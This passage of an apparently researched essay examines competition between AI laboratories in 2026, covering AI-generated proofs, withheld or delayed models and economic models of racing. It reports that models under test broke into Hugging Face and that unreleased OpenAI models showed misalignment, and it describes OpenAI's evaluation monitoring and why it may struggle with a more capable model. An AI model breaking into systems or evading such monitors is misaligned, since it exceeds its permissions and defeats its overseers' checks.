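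OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation, and Brown added that the model ran on computer clusters with heightened security and no live web access. He also acknowledged that the company's monitors used to run only once customers were using a model, not during evaluations.

OpenAI had changed that in August, a few weeks after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. Under the new rules, software inspects the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If something looks wrong, automated investigators read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. SecurityWeek says serious alerts go at once to staff, who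 must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

The rules cover evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools, so they should have covered this one. They had been in force for only a few weeks, and this was a severe test of them. The successful effort on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of about 410,000 a second. Keeping up would take roughly 70,000 people reading without a break. People could therefore see only what the monitoring software selected, and that software had to detect misconduct by a model more capable than any it had monitored.

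Changing models partway through adds another difficulty, because a further trained version may behave differently from the one staff have already checked. Testers had complained in 2025 about OpenAI's practice of testing one version and releasing another for this reason. OpenAI's post does not mention a new safety check before the change.

Outsiders could verify the proof because OpenAI published it with the Lean code. They had to take the company's word for almost everything else, including the start of training, the number of agents, the isolation, and whether the monitors raised any alarms. OpenAI has reported no harm from the run, and there is no evidence of any.

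Mathematics is also about the safest task one could give 10,000 agents. They needed only a stored copy of the internet and somewhere to run code, so OpenAI gave up little by isolating them. In a race to find software vulnerabilities or design a drug, agents would be more useful with access to live systems or laboratory equipment, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to give them that access. Willison himself drew the comparison with security. An attacker who hears that a program has an undisclosed flaw can now set agents to find it, so a rumour of the flaw may be as useful as a description.

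On 7 September, between the proof and its announcement, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. Pachocki was writing about training smarter models, and his warning about recklessness was not aimed at a well-isolated run on a mathematics problem. Still, if OpenAI can change its plans within a day of hearing a rumour, it may find it hard to go slowly when the stakes are higher.

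### Tao's warning about secrecy

On 3 September, before OpenAI had announced anything, Tao (2026) worried about a scenario in which an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would spoil it as a source of further ideas. Two days later he suggested that companies should compete to be first to announce a new mathematical insight, and not just a solution. By 8 September the scenario had more or less happened, and he turned to its effect on how mathematicians treat one another.

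Tao (2026) argues in a series of posts that AI has made solutions easy to produce, so promising problems are now the scarce resource. "Even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a huge AI effort to finish it before the people who found it have explored it properly. Researchers may respond by keeping their research topics secret, which would reverse centuries of open science. Tao also faults the AI companies for not disclosing their failures, because outsiders can't tell which problems are still hard for AI.

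The stopping-time example from the section on protein structures shows why secrecy would help. In that example, a faster rival made it best to publish sooner, at a much lower quality, and a rumour can now have the same effect overnight. A mathematician who keeps quiet regains the time to write a decent paper. Under the crystallographers' old custom, by contrast, announcing a project protected it.

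Secrecy would also weaken the argument that the priority rule encourages disclosure. Mathematicians would still publish finished results, but colleagues would hear less about half-formed ideas and failed attempts, and might waste years repeating the failures. Tao's evidence is a single spectacular case, and it is too early to say whether mathematicians have become more secretive. But the incentive he describes is real. In the Navier–Stokes case, for example, Buckmaster would not tell OpenAI what he had solved.

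On 11 September Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration. Their central complaint was that companies are harming both mathematics and mathematicians by using open problems as a benchmark (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). This was a considerable change for Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

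### Yang–Mills, Riemann and a same-day tie

The declaration did not slow the companies down. In early October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. In the satirical essay *Why are we even doing all this?*, the physicist Gambhir (2026) called them "highly obscure barely-readable facts" that OpenAI had compiled to raise interest in its stock market listing.

On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but complained in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. This was the company's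 second time in trouble over credit in three months, and the complaint came from the people it needed to judge its result.

Lean checks the logic of a proof, so people need only make sure that the statement in the file is the one they wanted to prove. A laboratory can therefore announce a theorem within hours of finding it, with very little risk of being wrong. Before Lean, a hasty proof of a famous problem was quite likely to contain an error, and the fear of public embarrassment gave its author a reason to wait. By removing most of the danger of false claims in mathematics, Lean has also removed one of the few things that used to slow a race down. However, Lean does not check whether a result is new, so it would have accepted the ten Erdős solutions that other people had already published.

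A proof in Lean need not be readable either. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with an internal Anthropic model, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day, so mathematicians knew that the most famous conjecture in their subject was true before any of them could explain why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected that the proof would take some time to digest, but was glad that there was at least a human author to ask. By 25 November someone had posted a version of 76,000 lines. The five days between the two versions harmed nobody, but waiting for the second would have spared readers a good deal of trouble.

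How much this matters depends on what one thinks a proof is for. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who have answers without understanding do not know what to ask next, so understanding cannot be separated from usefulness. The Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He writes that mathematicians have long accepted proofs too large for any one person to absorb, and that a community can work out together what an AI's proof means. Later work on the fluid problems gives his view some support. Alpöge and Buckmaster took some of the time that the September race had denied them, and on the same day as the Riemann proof, Tao reported that they and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up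 with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster also had a proof for Navier–Stokes without a force, a stronger result than OpenAI's, though Tao thought the paper still needed work.

Three days later, on 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of a famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs came with Lean versions. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of the better-known P ≠ NP problem. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs, yet computers can find the determinant quickly, and nobody had known a quick way to find the permanent. The theorem is that, for ordinary numbers, no method can calculate the permanent using only a polynomial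 number of additions and multiplications.

OpenAI had needed 105 hours to find and check its Navier–Stokes proof. Unless its models had become much faster since September, it probably already had a proof of VP ≠ VNP when Anthropic published, and released it that day because it had nothing more to gain by waiting.

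## Models held back or delayed, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full model. The company had trained it to predict the next word in eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening for several coherent paragraphs. In one example, it continued an invented news story about unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, and promised to discuss its decision again in six months.

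Laboratories that wait, as OpenAI did, show that it is possible to resist the pressure to release. They may also gain prestige, because withholding a model draws attention to what it can do.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. In the meantime, it gave researchers at four universities and institutes access to the larger versions.

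In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI built software that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's writing, but considered the software too unreliable to use alone. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse" of the versions already released, but admitted it could not see everything people did with them.

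The delay had little downside for OpenAI, because it had no product to sell. It allowed nine months of research on how convincing machine-written text could be, while that text was still fairly easy to recognise. It probably prevented little harm, since nobody seems to have been using the smaller versions for anything serious. Others were also catching up. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. A student in Munich, Connor Leahy, had also tried to copy it, but decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI. The announcement clearly prompted both efforts by giving them a target, and the paper described roughly how to reach it.

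Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, complained that the company was spreading fear and hype while preventing other scientists from checking its work. OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before the announcement, and newspapers reported that it might be too dangerous to release. A company that wanted only to avoid harm could have said much less. But OpenAI also did things that publicity alone would not have required: it kept to its plan for a staged release, studied the results, and released the full model when it found little misuse.

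### Claude in 2022

Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic handled its first chatbot more quietly. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

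The delay gave Anthropic time for research and may have postponed the chatbot race by some months. It did not prevent the race, and if the accounts of ChatGPT's origins are right, a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot helped start it. The delay also let OpenAI reach the public first. ChatGPT became the name people used for chatbots in general, and Anthropic has never had as large a public following.

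Anthropic's position recovered despite the delay. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, a newsletter from spring 2026, reports that Anthropic's latest funding round would value the company at more than $900 billion, potentially above OpenAI. Much of that growth came from selling to businesses and programmers, so the valuation does not prove that the delay did no harm. It does suggest that a laboratory can lose one race for attention without losing its place at the frontier, a loss that executives who refuse to wait often seem to fear.

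### Delay as a costly signal

Any company can say that it cares about safety. A costly signal is an act that is credible because it involves a loss that someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to accept. Scholars of international relations use this idea to study threats and promises between states. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, applied it to AI.

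They distinguished four kinds of cost. A laboratory can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money it will not get back, for example on a testing centre. It can accept instalment costs, which it keeps paying over time, or reducible costs, which it pays at once but may recover later by behaving well. They treated Claude's delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue. They wrote that the company, by waiting, had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". But they also thought that hardly anyone had noticed, because Anthropic had put its explanation in the middle of a long document.

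A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows when a delay reveals whether a laboratory cares about safety. Let c be what the laboratory loses in sales and standing by waiting, B what it gains from a reputation for care, and s the value it places on the added safety itself. It waits if B + s is greater than c. For a careless laboratory, s is zero. If c is $500 million, B is $300 million and a careful laboratory's s is $250 million, the careful laboratory gains $50 million by waiting and the careless one would lose $200 million. Only the careful laboratory waits, so outsiders can tell them apart. If B rises to $600 million, both laboratories wait, and outsiders can no longer tell which one is careful.

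The more admiration laboratories get for delaying a release, the more of them will do it. This is good for safety, but it makes each delay less informative about their motives. An unnoticed delay like Claude's is strong evidence of sincerity for the few people who hear of it. Sam Altman's reaction to the paper shows that such comparisons matter to executives. He complained to Toner in October 2023 that it had criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor, a few weeks before she and three other directors dismissed him.

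### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's most famous withheld model, Mythos, became publicly known by accident in late March 2026, when a badly configured website exposed draft documents about it. The model was larger than any the company sold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that week that Anthropic believed it was far ahead of other models at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to the drafts, Mythos was very expensive to run, and Anthropic was trying to make it more efficient before any general release.

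Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the model had learned to find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic published a system card even though the public could not use the model. It gave access to about a dozen named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and its competitor Google, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers had a model as good.

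That head start was short, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. GPT-5.5 must have been nearly finished by 7 April, so the Mythos announcement cannot have prompted OpenAI to build it. Around the end of the month, OpenAI began giving a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to what Altman called "critical cyber defenders". This resembled Anthropic's arrangement, although OpenAI may have planned it before the Mythos announcement.

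*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the technology site TNW, reports Amodei's description of the decision in an October reply to a critic. Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. Anthropic also said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. On these dates, the partners had Mythos about two months before everyone else, but only weeks before the public could use a comparable model from OpenAI. Some of the four months from February to June would have gone on ordinary testing anyway, since OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4.

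The announcement had its clearest effect on the American government. Transformer cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give any more organisations access to Mythos. Officials worried that the model's abilities might reach the wrong people and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no specific legal authority to block the model's deployment, so Anthropic could have refused, at the risk of worsening an already bad relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". By August the laboratories were submitting models to a voluntary federal review whose details the government had not published.

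There is good evidence that Anthropic was exercising restraint. thezvi pointed out that cybersecurity was not a major category in Anthropic's safety policy, so the policy did not oblige the company to hold the model back. Anthropic also let a rival be first to release a model of similar ability to the public.

Some evidence also supports the showcase reading. The leaked draft and the White House's worries both suggest that Anthropic was short of computing power, and a company in that position can present a restriction it needs anyway as a matter of principle. While the public was waiting, officials were reportedly writing guidance to let federal agencies use Mythos, even though the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. National Security Agency staff who tested the model were reportedly impressed, and few ordinary launches could have helped the company's standing in Washington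 as much.

Cost alone does not convincingly explain why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, since, as thezvi observed, it could have charged a high price and seen who paid. Most likely, Anthropic was worried about attacks, and because computing was scarce, it gave up less by being cautious than it appeared to. It also benefited from the publicity, whether or not anyone there planned it.

### OpenAI pauses work on Astra

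OpenAI slowed down twice in the summer of 2026. Altman said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training. In August OpenAI said it was pausing some work because of its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company did so because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Altman added that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intended goals.

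The pause delayed customers by weeks at most, since Astra had a public price by 8 September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI also kept building Astra's successors, since the more capable model behind the proof was in training by 28 August. The main benefit of the pause was the new monitoring that OpenAI introduced that month. Such monitoring would have been harder to add during the largest training run, so even a few weeks' pause may have been worthwhile.

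Anthropic did not pause with OpenAI. Days earlier, it had published a 186-page report concluding that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a pause by one could have helped the other. OpenAI's pause was probably too short to help Anthropic much, and there is no sign that it did.

OpenAI had something to gain from pausing, though. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. He still considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. OpenAI gave the news of Astra's delay to Axios first, as companies do when they expect a story to reflect well on them, and Axios presented OpenAI as more cautious than Anthropic,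 a reversal of their usual reputations. But OpenAI was also telling customers and future investors that its best model might be dangerous and was not behaving as intended, a costly admission before a stock market listing.

Toner approved of the pause. She sees pacing as taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not as a delay of fixed length. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, was less satisfied. He told Fortune (2026) that improvised slowdowns were not enough and that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. His complaint about pacing is hard to answer because only OpenAI knew exactly what it had paused and when it had resumed.

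That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to support an international arrangement for slowing AI development. They argued that competitive pressure was too intense for any laboratory to slow down alone. The Astra pause shows that a laboratory can do so for a few weeks, but it is weak evidence about a longer delay because OpenAI ended the pause before anyone could overtake it.

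### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. According to the paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks long and is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay.

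*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists several further measures. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse, which had delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

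The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Amodei thinks letting models do this without human intervention would be dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

"A six-week delay is very substantial," he wrote, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, six weeks would be about half of it. He is right by that measure, but the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days from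 the group's model, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

The figure is small because Anthropic is delaying only one training run. Staff can still run smaller experiments and improve existing models, and the postponed run will probably benefit from what they learn. The 14-day wait affects the forecast more, provided Anthropic repeats it with every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They argue that waiting periods cause limited delay because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a different measure, a limit on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

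| Measure | Milestone it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
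| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

All these estimates come from one group or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and the group describes its figures for the longer waits as highly uncertain. The estimates also measure only time. If six weeks of security work stops somebody from stealing the next model, the delay will have been valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. Still, Amodei's figure and the forecasters' figure together suggest that if Anthropic slows down alone, it may give up a large part of its lead while the world gains very little time.

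No rival has publicly offered to wait with Anthropic. Constantin notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. It is too early to know whether anyone will overtake Anthropic before January.

In one respect, announcing this delay should do less to spread the race than announcing Mythos did. Rivals have a reason to hurry when they learn that a competitor has a remarkable model, as in the stopping-time example. If they learn instead that it will start training six weeks late, they have a little more time, which they could use for testing or for getting ahead.

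### Seven per cent

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. At the $900 billion valuation reported in the spring, that rise would be worth $63 billion. If investors reward a company for waiting, its delay is no longer a costly signal in Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's sense.

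That conclusion depends on why the shares rose. They had been trading for less than two weeks, and over the weekend people in the industry had been sharing a rumour that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed it as overblown or mistaken, and Anthropic had not confirmed it. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the rumour was true, in which case they were rewarding a supposed capability. The company also could not have counted on a rise, and its managers' choice of a delay that looked costly at the time is still some evidence of what they wanted.

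Amodei openly relies on the prestige of caution. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to keep up. Amodei writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. His account is plausible, since laboratories compete hard for few researchers, but he is describing his own success and gives no examples that outsiders could check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job.

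### The charge that Anthropic still races

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had already faced suspicion before the delay, in June, when it called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he did not think the call was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

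Anthropic's own documents give the critics some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the document the company had to file before selling shares that its central business plan was to use AI to improve AI. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals, and that it would not slow down unilaterally, apart from admitting independent evaluators. The November delay went further than the filing had led him to expect. It also fits the plan quite well, because a short wait before using each model for research does not stop the research.

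Amodei denies that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing others into both. He believes its safety standards are too low, so competition to match them does little to make up for faster progress towards superintelligence. He adds that Amodei also concedes that the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

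Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is harsher. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He revised the second speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculated that even if disaster were six more generations of Claude away and all progress stopped during each wait, the 14-day rule would delay it by only 84 days. He objects most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer waits unless competitors do. He thinks someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

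Readers of StanislavKrym's post argued over the same point. One, writing as RogerDearnaley, defended Amodei with a hypothetical numerical example. In it, AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if the most careful company develops it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. If that company stops and the others continue, the chance falls by 20 percentage points.

His conclusion depends on the other laboratories continuing. Suppose that stopping has some chance q of persuading every laboratory to slow down, and that a slower pace raises the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent (an invented figure). Stopping is then the better choice if 95q + 60(1 − q) is more than 80, which requires q to be above about 57 per cent. Häggström would reject the calculation because he thinks the duty to stop is unconditional. Most other people in the argument disagree about q, or about whether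 Anthropic is that much safer than its rivals. If the chance of a good outcome without Anthropic in the lead were 75 per cent, only 5 points lower than with it, q would only need to be above 25 per cent.

Another reader, Archimedes, asked whether there had been a real delay, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A third reader replied that somebody inside the company would expose a false claim made so publicly. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which may let them check what its computers do before January.

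## Telling the wish for prestige from the wish for revenue

AI laboratories would have reasons to hurry even if nobody in them cared about being first, because they compete for customers and need investors' money to pay for computing. Someone who thinks money explains the hurry could ignore prestige as a by-product. Several researchers have modelled races between AI developers, mostly with profit or market leadership as the reward, so their models help to show how much of the hurry money alone can explain.

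### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

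Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution.

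If the two teams learn their own abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. The 2026 study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* similarly reports that human participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that two firms have more trouble keeping to a slow pace when they hide their capabilities from each other. The results probably differ because the firms in this model keep adjusting their speed, so each can respond if it sees the other accelerate, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. Real laboratories choose repeatedly, but they often learn about each other from rumours, which may be wrong.

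Armstrong and colleagues' result depends on the assumptions that a team can gain speed by giving up safety and that only the first AI matters. The second assumption fits a race to build a world-transforming AI better than an ordinary product launch, after which the loser can still find customers.

### Why firms may also wait too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a product launch in which two firms can each deploy an AI immediately or test it first and decide later. Deployment reveals for certain whether the product is safe, while testing catches only some faults. If a deployed product is unsafe, the firm pays for some of the damage and withdraws the product. The firms build similar systems, so if one product is unsafe, the other probably is too. A firm that deploys first with a safe product keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

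The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. A safe product with the whole market earns its maker $1 billion a period, and an unsafe one costs its maker $1 billion. Firms that deploy together split the profit or loss. The products are either both safe or both unsafe. The first firm keeps 80 per cent of the market with a strong first-mover advantage and 60 per cent with a weak one. Reliable tests catch every fault, and unreliable ones three-quarters. The chance that the products are unsafe is 55 per cent in the first two rows and 60 per cent in the last.

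| Expected profit per firm, $ million | Both deploy at once | Both test first | Deploying alone | Testing while the rival deploys | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advantage, reliable tests | 175 | 225 | 260 | 90 | Both deploy |
| Weak advantage, reliable tests | 175 | 225 | 170 | 180 | Both test |
| Weak advantage, unreliable tests | 100 | 69 | 40 | 160 | Both test |

When the first-mover advantage is strong, each firm earns more by releasing its product without testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release untested products, even though both would earn more if both tested.

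When the advantage is weak and the tests are unreliable, the firms make the opposite mistake. They would earn more if both deployed at once, since testing will miss some faults that they must pay for later. But neither goes first, because a firm that waits can see whether its rival's product does harm, and so learn about its own product without taking the risk.

This waiting to learn from a competitor is excessive only in the sense that it lowers the firms' combined profits. Choi and colleagues show that if a catastrophe would do society enough damage, and the two periods matter about equally, the public is better off when both firms wait.

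A firm's beliefs about its rival can also decide the outcome. If the first firm keeps 65 per cent of the market and tests are reliable, each firm will test if it expects the other to test, and deploy if it expects the other to deploy. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both deploy a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A false rumour would be enough to start such a race. This fits reports that Altman rushed ChatGPT out because of a chatbot that Anthropic was in fact holding back.

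### Racing towards a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Each firm puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms.

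Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative value for them on average, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". If a firm could escape the catastrophe by leaving the race, it would have a good reason to leave.

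*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the attraction of winning from each laboratory's disregard for the danger it creates for others. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. Gan attributes 65 per cent of the extra risk of catastrophe to the contest for the prize, or 44 per cent if full-speed development is less dangerous.

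Gan set the strength of the contest to make the model's laboratories race at the speed the scenario assumed, so these percentages do not show that real laboratories are racing for a prize. The model also leaves out income from customers during the race. Gan calls the prize commercial leadership, but the equations would be the same if the prize were lasting fame.

### Adding prestige to the models

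Prestige fits easily into the enmity term, e, in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A team may mind losing because the winner takes all the customers or all the credit, and either reason makes e larger. The model would predict the same lack of caution in both cases, so we cannot infer a team's motive from its lack of caution.

In Choi and colleagues' model, the effect of prestige depends on how a firm can win it. If an announcement is enough, the firm can announce its product at once and still test it, as OpenAI did with Sora. The wish for prestige then gives the firm a reason to announce earlier but doesn't affect the release. But if people are impressed only by what they can try, prestige adds to the reward for deploying.

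Suppose the first firm to deploy gains prestige worth $60 million to it, or half that if the two tie. With a weak first-mover advantage and reliable tests, commercial interests alone would lead both firms to test before deploying. Once prestige is included, if its rival tests, deploying immediately is worth $230 million to a firm, compared with $225 million for testing too. If its rival deploys immediately, doing the same is worth $205 million, compared with $180 million for testing. Both firms therefore deploy untested products.

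Prestige also goes mostly to whoever is first, whereas a company that enters a market second can still earn revenue. Some evidence of this comes from Hugging Face, where users can "like" adapted versions of other people's models. *Racing to Release* (2026) found that versions released later tended to get fewer likes, even after adjusting for how promising they looked. Likes earn no money directly, so revenue is an unlikely explanation. But later versions may have fewer likes only because they had less time to collect them, and the paper's summary seems to describe the opposite effect.

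All these models treat a firm as a single decision-maker. A researcher who gets credit for a discovery keeps that credit after changing jobs, and does not usually pay the company's damages if the product harms someone. Making companies pay more for harm would therefore give managers a reason to wait, but would do little to change what the researcher wants.

### Two launches about an hour apart

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna "around an hour later", according to Willison (2026). Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, says the gap was minutes. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI halved its prices from the previous versions, to $2 and $10 for Sol and 10 and 50 cents for Luna. The day before, xAI had released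 Grok 4.7 at $2 and $6.

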